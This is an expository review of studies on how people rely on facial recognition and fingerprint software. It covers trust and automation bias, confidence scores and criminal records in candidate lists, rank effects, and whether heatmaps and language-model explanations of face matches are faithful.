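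Participants who trusted the system did worse when it was wrong than those who did not. Without labels, both groups averaged about 1.6 correct answers on the two pairs the system would get wrong. With the wrong labels, those who trusted the system averaged 1.06 and those who did not averaged 1.33. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044), and each person saw only two wrong labels. Still, it shows why better accuracy doesn't prove that someone is supervising the system well. Most participants would have raised their score by accepting every label, but then they would have corrected none of the system's errors.

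People with the same overall accuracy can also have used the system in different ways. Thirty-seven participants matched the system's accuracy, judging 38 of 40 pairs correctly. Eight of them accepted every label. Another eight corrected both of the system's errors but overruled two of its correct answers.

Almost a quarter of participants outperformed the system, with 22 making only one error and 15 making none. Those who equalled or beat it had averaged 85.7% accuracy at matching faces before they received any help, compared with 79.2% for the rest. High trust was also associated with higher accuracy. Carragher and colleagues suggest selecting people with both high ability and high trust for jobs that involve facial recognition. But the system made only two errors, so some participants may have beaten it by luck, and the faces were easier than the researchers intended.

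Using the system increased trust slightly, from an average of 7.5 out of 10 to 7.8. Of the 30 people who had not trusted it beforehand, 14 said afterwards that it had helped them. Only six of the 130 who had trusted it said that it had not. Nobody had learned during the task whether the system's answers were correct. Trust had fallen in Barragan and colleagues' experiment, where the labels were right only half the time, so people may judge a system partly by how often it agrees with what they see. If so, when the same lookalike fools both a person and an algorithm, their agreement would increase trust in a wrong answer.

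Participants knew the system was right 95% of the time, but on average they predicted they would be right only 81.5% of the time with its help. Four in five expected to do worse than the system alone. Not knowing a system's accuracy therefore cannot fully explain why people under-rely on it.

### Less time to look

Hua and colleagues studied how people compare two faces when they have only a few seconds to do it. They showed 129 people 78 pairs in three blocks, for 2, 5 or 10 seconds per pair. After the faces disappeared, participants gave an answer, saw the decision of a system that was right on 72 of the pairs, and then gave a final answer. Comparing the two answers showed the researchers when the system's decision had changed a participant's mind. But participants who disagreed with the system could not look at the faces again, whereas a real reviewer usually could.

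| Viewing time | Accuracy before seeing the decision | Accuracy after | Pairs on which people changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

The system helped most when people had the least time, though the gain was only about 2.6 percentage points larger at 2 seconds than at 10. People changed their answers more often under time pressure mainly because their first answers were less accurate, so they disagreed with the system more often. When they disagreed, they switched to its answer about half the time, however long they had to look. The effect of time pressure is not very robust, since neither an earlier experiment with an easier test nor a thesis experiment with 56 people (Hua, 2023) found a significant effect.

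These averages combine two opposite effects. The study's totals imply that accuracy rose from about 67% to 83% on pairs where the system was right, but fell from roughly 45% to 27% where it was wrong. When the system was wrong, participants gave up 44% of their initially correct answers at 2 seconds, 45% at 5 seconds and 31% at 10 seconds. Time pressure may have made people more likely to accept errors, but the differences were not statistically significant, and each block contained only two wrong decisions by the system.

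The next table uses the same totals to estimate what an average participant did across all 78 pairs, rounded to whole pairs.

| System's decision | Person agreed from the start | Person disagreed, then gave way | Person disagreed and overruled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (72 pairs) | 48 | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong (6 pairs) | 3 | 1 | 2 |

This participant under-relied on the system 12 times by rejecting its correct decisions, and over-relied on it once by abandoning a correct answer for a wrong one. On three other pairs, the participant and the system independently made the same mistake. When they disagreed, the participant switched to the system's answer about half the time if the system was right and about 40% of the time if it was wrong, so the participant was only slightly better than chance at choosing when to defer.

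People's own confidence had a much clearer influence on whether they switched to the system's answer. When the system was wrong, they switched on 33% of the pairs they had first marked "guess" and 7% of those they had marked "definitely". When it was right, the figures were 30% and 7%. Deferring when unsure is sensible, but it means people are most likely to adopt the system's errors on faces they find difficult. After seeing the system's decisions, people also chose "definitely" more often, for 44% of their answers instead of 34%.

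### Which kind of error does more harm

If every error counts equally, under-reliance is the larger problem in these experiments. *Computers are Better at Recognizing Faces than Cyborgs* (2022), a Marginal Revolution blog post about Carragher and Hancock's results, expresses that view in its title. An accurate algorithm would have made fewer mistakes if nobody could have overruled it. But the number of errors partly reflects the experiments' design. When a system is right on 72 pairs and wrong on six, people have 12 times as many chances to under-rely on it as to over-rely on it.

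In a criminal case, the two kinds of error also have very different costs. Rejecting a true match may lose a lead, which police might recover through other evidence. Accepting a false one can put an innocent person in jail. Suppose a false match does R times as much harm as a missed one. A reviewer should then accept a match only if the probability p that it is correct satisfies:

p > R / (1 + R)

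Hua and colleagues' system labelled 39 pairs "same" and was right about 36 of them, or 92.3%. A reviewer with no other information should therefore accept those labels only if a false match is less than 12 times as harmful as a missed one. If a false match is 100 times as harmful, a label needs a 99% chance of being correct to be worth accepting, so the reviewer should reject these labels even though each is probably correct.

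Half of the pairs in that experiment matched. If only one in 20 did, as could happen in a gallery search, about 39% of the system's "same" labels would be correct. Rejecting most of them would then be reasonable, even if false matches and missed matches were equally harmful. The experiments show that people often fail to benefit from an accurate algorithm, but not that detectives should accept more of its proposed matches.

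General distrust of the algorithm is not a good defence against false matches either, because people overrule it when it correctly says "different". Mueller and colleagues' algorithm identified all 16 mismatches, so every false match that participants accepted after seeing its output meant overruling a correct answer. To protect innocent people, a reviewer should demand strong evidence before accepting "same" but be slow to overrule "different". When police search without a threshold, the software never labels a candidate "different", so reviewers do not get this help in ruling people out.

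## A simulated police search with randomly assigned confidence scores

The candidate list from a police search often shows a score beside each face, and sometimes personal details such as a criminal record. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) tested how this information influences people's judgement. They assigned the scores and personal details at random, so neither could help identify the culprit.

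The two psychologists, from Towson University in Maryland, recruited 156 adults online and excluded seven who guessed the purpose of the study. They told the remaining 149 that they were comparing two facial recognition programs. Each participant reviewed two searches, each with a surveillance camera picture from a real criminal investigation and three candidates that the software had supposedly found. The researchers had found the candidates through Google image searches, so all six were presumably innocent. Participants rated how similar each candidate looked to the person in the surveillance picture, from 1 to 7. They then picked the candidate they believed had committed the crime, or "none of them". They could take as long as they liked.

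In the first type of search, all the faces were of White men and the candidates had "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. Participants read that a higher score meant the algorithm rated the face as more similar. In the second type, all the faces were of Black men and participants read a fact about each candidate's life. One had convictions for similar crimes, one was already in prison when the crime took place, and one had served in the US Coast Guard.

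| Shown beside the candidate | Average similarity rating | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Coast Guard service | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The last column includes only people who identified one of the three men, 110 in the search with scores and 84 in the search with personal details.

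The confidence score changed how alike people judged the faces to be, but not whom they chose. The differences in ratings between the three scores were statistically significant, while the identifications were split almost evenly, with 38, 35 and 37 people choosing the three candidates. By contrast, a criminal record changed the ratings only slightly, but the man who had one received more than half of the identifications.

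### What the scores did

The scores' effect on the ratings was large compared with the real differences between the faces. In a pilot study, 91 students rated the same three White candidates without scores, and the average ratings ranged from 2.95 to 3.73, a difference of 0.78. In the main experiment, the candidate with a score of 98 was rated 1.01 higher on average than the one with a score of 84, although the scores were randomly assigned to the three faces.

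Participants had just read a number that supposedly measured similarity when the researchers asked them for their own. Some may have moved their answer towards the algorithm's without noticing any greater resemblance between the faces, which would explain why the scores did not affect their choice of culprit.

The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the score on the ratings from the effect of order. The researchers shuffled the faces, but the first candidate always had a score of 98, the second 90 and the third 84, so people may have rated the first face higher because it came first. This matters less for the identifications, because the first candidate received only about a third of them even though both score and order favoured him.

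The experiment had only 110 identifications, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval for the top-scoring candidate's share of identifications runs from about 26% to 43%. All three scores were also high, and someone may consider a score of 84 out of 100 a good match too. The results might have been different if one candidate had scored 98 and the others 40.

The experiment also didn't include a group that saw the same faces without scores, so it can't show whether high scores make people more willing to pick somebody. In the search with scores, 74% of participants identified an innocent man, compared with 57% in the search with personal details. But pilot participants had rated the candidates in the search with scores as looking more like the culprit, and that alone could explain the difference.

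A newer experiment, *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026), does include people who saw no scores. It imitated the system used by the Italian police, which always returns 50 candidates, ordered from most to least similar. In the experiment, 180 laypeople studied a face for five seconds and then looked for it in a list of 50. They could bring the original face back at any time and compare it with a candidate side by side. Each person worked through ten lists, half of which contained the right face. A third of the participants saw no similarity percentages, a third saw them, and a third saw them but were told to ignore them.

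The percentages had no significant overall effect on correct or false identifications. When the right face was absent, participants picked someone on 31% of lists if they saw no percentages, 38% if they saw them, and 40% if they were told to ignore them. The effect may depend on the page layout. In the same order, the rates were 24%, 44% and 52% when faces appeared one at a time, and 31%, 30% and 22% when they appeared in a grid. With only 20 people in each combination of layout and instructions, this difference in the percentages' effect was not quite significant (p = 0.08). Naser and colleagues therefore provide no firm evidence that percentages cause false identifications, but they don't rule out a substantial effect when faces appear one at a time.

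The instruction to ignore the percentages did not help. In the one-at-a-time layout, people given this instruction called up the original face for comparison about 47 times over the ten lists, versus 27 times in each of the other two groups, but were no more accurate. This agrees with the Kent experiment, in which students could not disregard labels they knew to be unreliable.

### What a criminal record did

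The order of the faces could not explain the results of the search with personal details, because the researchers shuffled the details and kept the faces in place. Of the 84 people who identified someone, 43 chose the man with previous convictions, significantly more than chance would predict (p = 0.002). There is weaker evidence that participants also thought he looked more like the culprit. The three average similarity ratings did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.058), although the convicted man's rating was significantly higher than the Coast Guard veteran's. In a report published with the article, one peer reviewer objected that Stewart and Kukucka had interpreted the overall result as if it were significant.

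Participants may have reasoned that a convicted robber is more likely to commit another robbery. A detective may reasonably consider this when deciding whom to investigate, but it doesn't help determine whether two photographs show the same face. If a criminal record influences the reviewer's comparison and the detective then treats the record as further evidence alongside the match, it is counted twice. Stewart and Kukucka warn about this double counting even when the identification is correct. A record is also less useful in a gallery of booking photographs, where everyone has been arrested at least once.

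Twenty-two people chose the man who was in prison when the crime took place. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that these participants noticed the word "incarcerated" but not the dates, and took it as another sign of guilt. The attention check at the end of the study makes this plausible. Participants had to pick out the true statements from a list of six about the candidates they had seen, and only 21 of the 149 (14%) made fewer than two mistakes. Someone guessing at random would do that well 11% of the time. The researchers had planned to exclude everyone who failed the check, but that would have left very few people, so they kept all the participants.

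Other experiments support the idea that personal details matter. Stewart and Kukucka cite one by Charman and colleagues. Mock investigators compared four suspects with a computer-generated composite of a culprit's face, and gave the highest similarity rating to the suspect two eyewitnesses had supposedly implicated, even though the researchers had picked him at random. Even neutral details can have an effect. Burton reports in *Identity Documents Bias Face Matching* that people were more likely to judge two photographs as the same person when one of them appeared in a passport, driving licence or student card. The bias disappeared when the documents left out details such as a name and date of birth, which suggests that these details caused it rather than the document's official look.

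The criminal record seemed to influence participants more than the score did, but the record search used Black faces and the score search used White ones. Most participants (69%) were White, and people generally find it harder to compare faces of another race. Harder comparisons tend to leave more room for bias, so the record might have had less effect with White faces, or the scores more effect with Black ones. Stewart and Kukucka acknowledge this and suggest, as an alternative, that a story about a person may simply be more persuasive than a number, but their data can't show which explanation is right.

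### Whether police reviewers would be more biased or less

Stewart and Kukucka believe their results underestimate the bias in real searches, for three reasons. The candidates did not look much like the culprits, whereas a search of millions of faces finds much closer lookalikes. Participants saw only three candidates, while real lists can contain dozens or hundreds. Inattentive participants probably diluted the effects, since details they had not read could not influence them.

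The first reason is the most convincing. Masks more than doubled the influence of labels in the Maryland experiments, which suggests that people rely more on other information when the faces provide little. A close lookalike might have the same effect. The point about inattention applies equally to the results Stewart and Kukucka did not expect. If many participants overlooked the scores, the even split of identifications is weaker evidence that scores are harmless.

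The bias may also be weaker among professionals. None of the participants was a facial examiner, and each saw only one list with scores, so they could not learn how far to trust the software. One peer reviewer pointed out that examiners compare faces feature by feature, often over a long period, and give more cautious answers than untrained people. Stewart and Kukucka reply that most people who run these searches are not examiners. They cite a US government report finding that only 5% of the FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training in it.

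Professional experience may not protect people from bias. Fingerprint examiners in a study by Dror and Charlton reversed 17% of their own earlier judgements of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. In the only direct comparison of experts and novices that Stewart and Kukucka know of, misleading information influenced experienced crime scene investigators as much as it did students.

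The experiment also leaves out searches that find the right person. The culprit was never on the list, so every identification was an error, and the results can't show whether a score would help people pick out a true match. Participants lost no useful information by ignoring the random scores, but reviewers in a real search sometimes would, because true matches tend to score highest.

### Rank order in fingerprint searches

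Fingerprint databases also return ranked lists, and psychologists have tested how the ranking affects examiners in their normal work. *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability of Subsequent Examiner Conclusions* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) describes three such experiments, the first of which appeared in a journal in 2012. An AFIS, or automated fingerprint identification system, is the software that searches the database. In the first experiment, 23 working examiners did the comparisons as part of their routine casework, without knowing they were in a study. This avoids the main weakness of an online experiment, in which nobody has to take responsibility for a mistake.

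Each examiner received 160 fingerprint marks of low or medium quality, each with a list of 10 or 20 candidates from a database of about 3,000 people. The researchers put the true match first, near the top, near the bottom or last, or left it out, and varied its position between examiners. Examiners had to compare each mark with every candidate on its list, which produced 55,200 comparisons.

When the true match was on the list, the examiners failed to identify it 27% of the time, either by ruling it out or by calling the comparison inconclusive. They missed it in 26% of cases when it came first, 28% near the top, 31% near the bottom and 26% when it came last. These differences were not statistically significant. But examiners spent longer on the true match when it came first, and shorter comparisons led to more errors. When they compared prints quickly, they were more likely to miss a match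 further down the list than one at the top, but position made less difference when they took longer.

The examiners also wrongly declared 49 matches, mostly with the first or second candidate. In 37 of these cases, the examiner had reported more than one match on the same list, probably by clicking the wrong button. The other 12 errors were 0.02% of all comparisons and also clustered near the top of the list.

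That clustering may be due to resemblance as well as rank. The researchers moved only the true match, so the first of the other candidates was normally the one the software rated most similar to the mark. Dror and Wertheim argue that resemblance cannot explain the pattern, because examiners also made false matches on lists that contained the true match further down. This argument is not conclusive, because an examiner who judges each print separately can mistake a lookalike for a match whether or not the true match comes later. Also, once the researchers excluded probable clicking errors, too few false matches remained on those lists to show a clear effect of position.

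In this research, rank affected how long examiners looked, which in turn affected whether they missed a match when working fast. It may also have contributed to a few false matches. Stewart and Kukucka's summary, that examiners favoured whichever print happened to be at the top, is broader than these results support.

In the other two experiments, the researchers altered the scores and shuffled some of the lists. Changing the range of scores had no significant overall effect on how many matches examiners missed, and Dror and Wertheim conclude that scores influence examiners less than rank does. Like the even split of identifications in the Towson experiment, this suggests that a number beside a candidate may have little effect on the final decision. Examiners missed more matches on shuffled lists than on lists in their original order in the second experiment, but there was no such difference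 in the third. Dror and Wertheim therefore don't recommend hiding the ranking until researchers have checked whether the ranking helps examiners more than it biases them.

Rank could matter more in facial recognition, because a detective who sees a convincing first candidate may not look at the rest. These examiners had to go through every list in full, even after finding a match.

### Errors on lists without scores or ranks

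People make many mistakes with candidate lists even when they see only photographs. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested this with real Australian passport applications in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. Commercial software searched more than a million passport photographs for each applicant and returned the eight most similar faces. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar face with an earlier photograph of the applicant. They showed the eight faces in random order so that participants could not rely on rank.

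In the first experiment, 36 students were right on 45% of lists for adults, 41% for adolescents and 39% for children. The second experiment compared untrained people with two groups of passport office staff, and everyone had 18 seconds per list.

| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review candidate lists | 24 | 48.1% |
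| Facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "not there" every time would have been right on 50% of the lists but would never have caught a fraudulent application. The passport officers checked an average of 60 candidate lists a day in their jobs, but they did no better than untrained people. Among both officers and examiners, those with more years in the passport office were not more accurate. Individual accuracy ranged from 20% to 85%.

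Most of the errors were false identifications. The average person picked the wrong face in 40% of decisions, according to *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers can prevent costly mistakes* (2018), a Route Fifty article by one of the researchers. Examiners avoided many of these errors by choosing a stranger less often, whether or not the applicant was on the list, but they missed true matches about as often as everyone else. Examiners might have learned to notice differences between faces, or people who are good at this may be more likely to become examiners and stay in the job. The 69% figure is also imprecise because there were only seven examiners.

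The test was difficult for reasons that won't apply to every police search. The two photographs of an adult applicant were taken almost ten years apart on average, and the 18-second limit allowed little more than two seconds per candidate. But passport photographs are far clearer than most surveillance stills. White and colleagues attribute many of the false identifications to the close lookalikes in a large database, the same problem eyewitnesses faced in lineups drawn from large galleries.

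A reviewer who never sees a score can still pick the wrong person very often, so hiding scores would leave the largest source of error in place. But a reviewer who is unsure which of eight similar faces is the right one has good reason to look for other clues, such as a high score or a criminal record.

Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, varied the number of candidates and found that lists of 100 led to more false identifications and fewer correct ones than shorter lists. People also took longer to respond and were less confident. This was true of experienced reviewers as well as beginners. Response times suggested that people who found the right face usually did so quickly, while those who searched without success often ended up guessing.

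A longer list is therefore more likely to include the culprit, but the reviewer is less likely to recognise him. Longer lists may also increase the influence of rank. The fingerprint examiners spent less time on a matching print when the list had 20 candidates than when it had 10, and they tended to miss matches lower down when they made quick comparisons. New York's system gives reviewers at least twice as many candidates as the long lists that Heyer and colleagues tested.

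## Heatmaps, feature scores and written reasons

A similarity score shows a reviewer how alike the software found two faces, but not why. Computer scientists have developed explanations to fill this gap, including heatmaps, separate scores for features such as the nose or eyes, and written reasons. A reviewer who could see that a match depended on a pair of sunglasses would have good reason to reject it.

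An explanation can help in this way only if it is faithful, meaning that it identifies what actually affected the score. People may find an explanation persuasive even if it is unfaithful. A faithful explanation of a false match can also be persuasive, because it points to real resemblances between two different people.

### How software makes a heatmap

Many methods hide parts of a face and measure what happens to the score. Lu and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps*, present one called S-RISE, which works without access to the inside of the network. It only needs to submit altered photographs and record the scores that come back:

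1. Create 1,000 random masks, each a pattern of soft-edged spots. Multiplying a photograph by a mask leaves the face visible at the spots and darkens it elsewhere.
2. Apply the first mask to the probe image, compare the result with the unmasked second photograph, and record the similarity score.
3. Repeat this for the other 999 masks.
4. Multiply each mask by its score and add the results together.

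If M₁ is the first mask and s₁ its score, the heatmap H for N masks is:

H = s₁M₁ + s₂M₂ + … + s_N M_N

Suppose each part of the face is visible under 500 of the masks. If the score averages 0.60 when the left eye is visible and 0.45 when the left cheek is visible, the scores total 300 for the eye and 225 for the cheek, so the eye appears in a hotter colour. Masking the second photograph instead produces a map of that photograph.

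S-RISE shows which parts of the faces are similar, but not which parts count against a match. A later method, CorrRISE, which Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024) describe in *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification*, can show both. For each pixel, it calculates the correlation between the pixel's visibility under each mask and the resulting score. The map marks a pixel as similar if showing it tended to raise the score, and as dissimilar if showing it tended to lower the score. But the correlation does not depend on how high the scores are overall, so a weak match can produce as vivid a map as a strong one.

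Feature scores come from a similar procedure. In *Found in Translation*, Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) remove a named part of the face, such as the nose, from both photographs and recompute the similarity score. If the score falls, that part had made the faces more alike. The user sees a coloured map and a table with a value for each part.

Methods that hide small areas of a face can miss resemblances that involve the whole face. The maps in *Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification* (2022), for example, cannot show that two faces have the same shape or skin colour. Most methods also explain only one pair of photographs at a time. *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024) extends them to searches by making a map for each of the top candidates, so a reviewer with a list of 200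 candidates would have 200 maps to study.

### Testing whether a map is faithful

According to *Bridging Human Concepts and Computer Vision for Explainable Face Verification* (2024), an explanation is faithful if the features it marks as important affect the model's decision. One way to test this is to delete pixels, starting with the most strongly highlighted, and count how many must be removed before the score falls below the threshold. Fewer deletions indicate a better map. But a face with missing pixels is unlike the images used to train the network, and that alone may lower the score.

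Another test replaces the network's parameters with random numbers. A method that ignored the network and coloured the middle of every face, where the eyes and nose are, could produce convincing maps, but it would produce the same maps for the randomised network. Lu and colleagues ran this test on CorrRISE and got meaningless patterns, as expected of a method that depends on the network.

Neither test can show which part of a face a map should have highlighted, because nobody knows the right answer for an ordinary photograph. In *Explainable Face Recognition*, Williford, May and Byrne (2020) solved this with a test they call the "inpainting game", which uses faces they created so that the answer is known.

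The test starts with two photographs of the same person, called the probe and the mate. Software repaints one region of the mate, such as the nose, to create a lookalike who differs from the real person only there. It also repaints the same region in a copy of the probe, so that the two altered photographs show the same new person. The heatmap method receives the original probe, the original mate and the repainted mate. It must mark the parts of the probe that match the real person better than the lookalike, so any pixels it marks outside the repainted region are false alarms.

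Williford and colleagues test each heatmap by copying the pixels it marks from the repainted probe, which the heatmap method never sees, into the original probe. If the method has found the pixels the network relies on, the network will match this blended face to the lookalike. They do this instead of scoring each map by its overlap with the nose, since not every pixel of the nose matters to the network.

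The researchers repainted eight regions in 561 photographs of 95 people, which gave them 3,648 sets of images. They kept only the sets in which the network being tested could distinguish the real person from the lookalike. For one network, that left 543 sets, or about 15%.

On this network, the best method changed the identity of 44% of the faces when the false alarm rate was 1%, and 82% when it was 5%. An older method changed 14% and 63%. One of the newer methods did well on noses but almost completely failed on eyebrows at the 1% rate (6.5%, compared with 72% for the best method) because it could not separate the eyebrows from the eyes. Which method worked best also depended on the network, and a reviewer could not see any of these differences by looking at a heatmap.

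The game is easier than explaining a real false match in one respect, because all the differences are in one region. Williford and colleagues note that real lookalikes rarely differ in only one compact feature. They also report that the area around the eyes and nose dominates almost every comparison. Faithful maps of false and true matches may therefore look much alike.

Some displays also leave out the evidence against a match. *XAIface*, by Mirabet-Herranz, Winter and colleagues, describes a toolkit that combines several explanation methods. One of them, FV-RISE, displays a map of similar regions when the algorithm accepts a pair and a map of dissimilar regions when it rejects one, even if the decision is wrong. A reviewer checking a false match would see the similar regions that supported it, but would need a different map to see the dissimilar regions that should have raised doubts.

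### What people make of heatmaps and feature scores

Many of these projects aim to make people trust facial recognition more, which is an improvement only when the system is trustworthy. Doh and colleagues surveyed 61 people and found that 78% preferred maps of named face parts, while 12% preferred a standard heatmap. Several participants said the named parts were closer to how they compare faces themselves. About three-quarters found the explanations clear, although one participant could not understand where a value of 64% had come from.

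The survey measured preference and perceived clarity, which are closer to persuasiveness than to faithfulness. One participant chose the most detailed version because "It contains more details, making it seem more accurate". Another preferred the standard heatmap and did not want a translation into human terms if it was less accurate about what the AI was doing.

That participant had a point, because when Doh and colleagues altered one part of a face, the map sometimes marked unaltered parts as dissimilar too. They suggest that the network processes the face as a whole, so changing the mouth can affect how it represents the rest of the face. The score for the nose may therefore depend on other parts of the face, even though the table lists it separately.

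In *Do explanations expose bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025) tested whether heatmaps help people recognise a biased model. They trained one face recognition network on a balanced set of artificial faces, and two others on data in which either the light-skinned or the dark-skinned faces appeared only from the front. They made heatmaps by tracing each network's output back through its layers to the pixels. Each of the 40 participants completed 32 trials comparing maps from different networks.

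There is no sign that the maps helped participants spot the bias. When the biased network was trained on only frontal images of dark-skinned faces, participants favoured the fair network 52.8% of the time, which is not significantly different from guessing (p = 0.36). When it was trained on only frontal images of light-skinned faces, they chose the biased network 58.1% of the time (p = 0.005). Their confidence was not consistently related to the model's fairness either. The statistical test treats each person's many answers as independent, so the evidence that the maps misled people is weaker than the p-value suggests.

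Participants in that experiment judged models, whereas a police reviewer judges a particular match. The closest experiments on individual decisions used other kinds of images. In one, 54 people used a search system to identify hotels from photographs, which resembles checking a candidate list. Those who also saw visual explanations were no more accurate or confident than those who did not. In another, 381 UK residents tried to detect deepfake images of faces with the help of an AI system. Visual explanations increased their accuracy and trust, but did not make them better at deciding when to follow the AI. They still often accepted its wrong answers and rejected its correct ones.

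*I think you need help! Here's why* (2024) tested software that read people's facial expressions and offered hints when they seemed to need them. People who received a reason with each hint trusted the system much more (an effect size of 1.29 standard deviations) and accepted more hints. Accepting a useless hint does little harm, so this may not have been a problem there, but the same change in someone reviewing criminal suspects could be dangerous.

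A number can also serve as an explanation. Ng (2024) tested this with face matching in a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration*. Ng first compared people who saw scores for how similar or different two faces were with people who had no help from AI, and found that the scores affected performance. In a further experiment, Ng displayed dissimilarity scores beside incorrect AI labels to see whether the scores would help people trust those labels less. They neither calibrated trust nor changed people's decisions.

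In an earlier experiment in the thesis, help from an unreliable AI made people more likely to say two faces belonged to the same person, whether or not they did. Ng's results give no reason to expect scores to correct that kind of bias. They are consistent with Carragher and Hancock's finding that people did not use borderline scores to identify the labels that needed checking.

### Reasons in plain language

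Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, can describe why two faces seem to match. In *VerLM*, Hannan, Bukhari and colleagues (2026) trained such a model at Carnegie Mellon University to write either a short or a detailed justification. It learned from tens of thousands of examples written by another language model, Llama.

Llama first described each face separately. It was then given the two descriptions and the correct answer, and wrote a paragraph explaining why the photographs did or did not show the same person. VerLM therefore learned from explanations written to justify a given answer, not from records of how an examiner or a face recognition network reached its decision.

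Hannan and colleagues measured how closely VerLM's wording resembled Llama's. On METEOR, a scale from 0 to 1 that counts shared words and synonyms, the main version scored 0.40 for short explanations and 0.35 for detailed ones. Llama's text may be wrong about the faces, so a high score does not show that an explanation is accurate. The researchers did not test the explanations on users, and they list usefulness and faithfulness as subjects for future work.

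In one published example, Llama attributed a non-match to differences in hairstyle and eye colour, after describing both photographs as showing a woman with fair, warm skin. VerLM also called the pair a non-match, citing skin tone, hair colour and facial structure, even though it had just described both people as having dark brown hair and a defined jawline.

In *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*, Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues (2026) used four general-purpose models instead of training a new one. Each model compared 200,000 pairs of photographs from a public dataset and gave a similarity score and a justification for each pair. In a second stage, one model combined the answers of two others. Depending on the version, it also received their written reasons, the photographs, or both.

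The table compares MagFace, a dedicated face recognition system, with the best single model and the best combination. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. The last column shows how many true matches each system missed when the threshold allowed only one false match in 10,000 comparisons.

| System | Equal error rate | True matches missed at the strict threshold |
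|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Best single vision-language model | 1.3% | 21.4% |
| Best combination | 1.1% | 30.5% |

The language models look better in the middle column, but they missed far more true matches at the very low false match rate needed to search a large gallery. MagFace's equal error rate is also surprisingly high. Hannan and colleagues cite 99.65% accuracy for an older network on the same dataset, so the comparison may understate what dedicated systems can do.

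Adding the written reasons to a combination of photographs and scores barely improved accuracy, lowering the equal error rate from 1.08% to 1.06%. Estrada-Real and colleagues value the reasons mainly as a way for people to understand and challenge a decision. They assessed the reasons by inspecting a few difficult cases themselves, checking whether the text referred to visible features and expressed suitable doubt. They left the effect on users' understanding and trust to future work.

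In one case, a model called Gemma gave a false match a score of 0.92. Its justification described the eyes, nose and mouth as nearly identical and suggested that the photographs showed the same person. Estrada-Real and colleagues judged the text specific, consistent with the score and grounded in the photographs, so it was a good explanation by their criteria even though it supported the wrong conclusion.

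### Features that are not in the picture

Other justifications describe things that nobody could see in the photographs. Sony, Jain and Ross (2026), in *MLLM-based Textual Explanations for Face Comparison*, asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to compare a face in profile with a face seen from the front. It correctly answered that they matched, but its reasons included a similar ear structure and a consistent eye shape, which a reader could not verify from two such different angles. The text also mentioned that the profile view affected how much of the nose and lips was visible. A test that counted only correct answers would have missed these unverifiable reasons.

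This can happen because a language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each from what is likely given the images and the words so far. In its training data, descriptions of matching faces often mention the jawline, the nose and the eyes. Once the model has written "match", these phrases become likely continuations even if the image contains little evidence for them, and the sentence is just as fluent. *Beyond Generation* (2026) describes the same problem in deepfake detection, where a model justified its answer with a distortion that did not exist in the image.

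Giving the language model the output of dedicated face recognition systems makes its answers more accurate but does not consistently make its explanations more faithful. Sony and colleagues tested this on 10,000 image pairs, which included surveillance images and faces at extreme angles. With similarity scores from six systems, GPT-4o correctly rejected 76.9% of the non-matching pairs and accepted 69.0% of the matching ones. When it also received the systems' decisions, these figures rose to 98.6% and 75.1%. A commercial system, which gave no reasons, rejected every non-matching pair and accepted 99.7% of the matching ones.

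A language model that has seen the algorithm's decision may simply argue for it, so its text is not separate evidence. Even when the model sees only the photographs, its reasons do not describe how another system reached its answer. In *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025), GPT-4o wrote explanations for the results of AdaFace, a dedicated facial recognition system, and in some cases corrected AdaFace's errors. These corrections make GPT-4o useful as a second opinion, but they also show that its explanations do not describe how AdaFace reached its results.

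Sony and colleagues also tried to measure how strongly a text supports a match. They collected explanations from a language model that had been given the correct answer, and built one statistical model of the texts about matching pairs and another of the texts about non-matching pairs. They then calculated a likelihood ratio for each new explanation, using its text as the evidence. A high ratio means that the explanation resembles those written about true matches. But the calculation uses only the text, so a fluent description of an ear that isn't visible can also score highly. Sony and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the ratio as an indirect measure of reliability.

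### The case for models that people can follow

In *Interpretable Algorithmic Forensics* (2023), law professor Brandon Garrett and computer scientist Cynthia Rudin call for "glass box" models, which people can understand directly. They argue that the criminal justice system should not depend on explanations added to a black box afterwards.

Part of the argument comes from Rudin's earlier paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). An explanation that reproduced everything a model did would be equivalent to the model and make the original unnecessary. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and its user cannot tell which. Rudin also objects that a heatmap shows which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In her example, the heatmaps explaining why a photograph might show a husky and why it might show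 a flute look almost the same.

Garrett and Rudin dispute the claim, often made by defenders of black boxes, that society must choose between accuracy and understanding because black boxes are more accurate. They point to research in which interpretable models performed as well as black boxes or better, including models that predict reoffending from a few facts such as age and previous convictions. A model that people can follow is also easier to correct, because they can notice when it has used a wrong fact or ignored an important one. Black boxes make such errors harder to correct in criminal cases, where data are often poor and a defendant needs to be able to challenge the evidence. Garrett and Rudin conclude that a government should have to justify using a black box.

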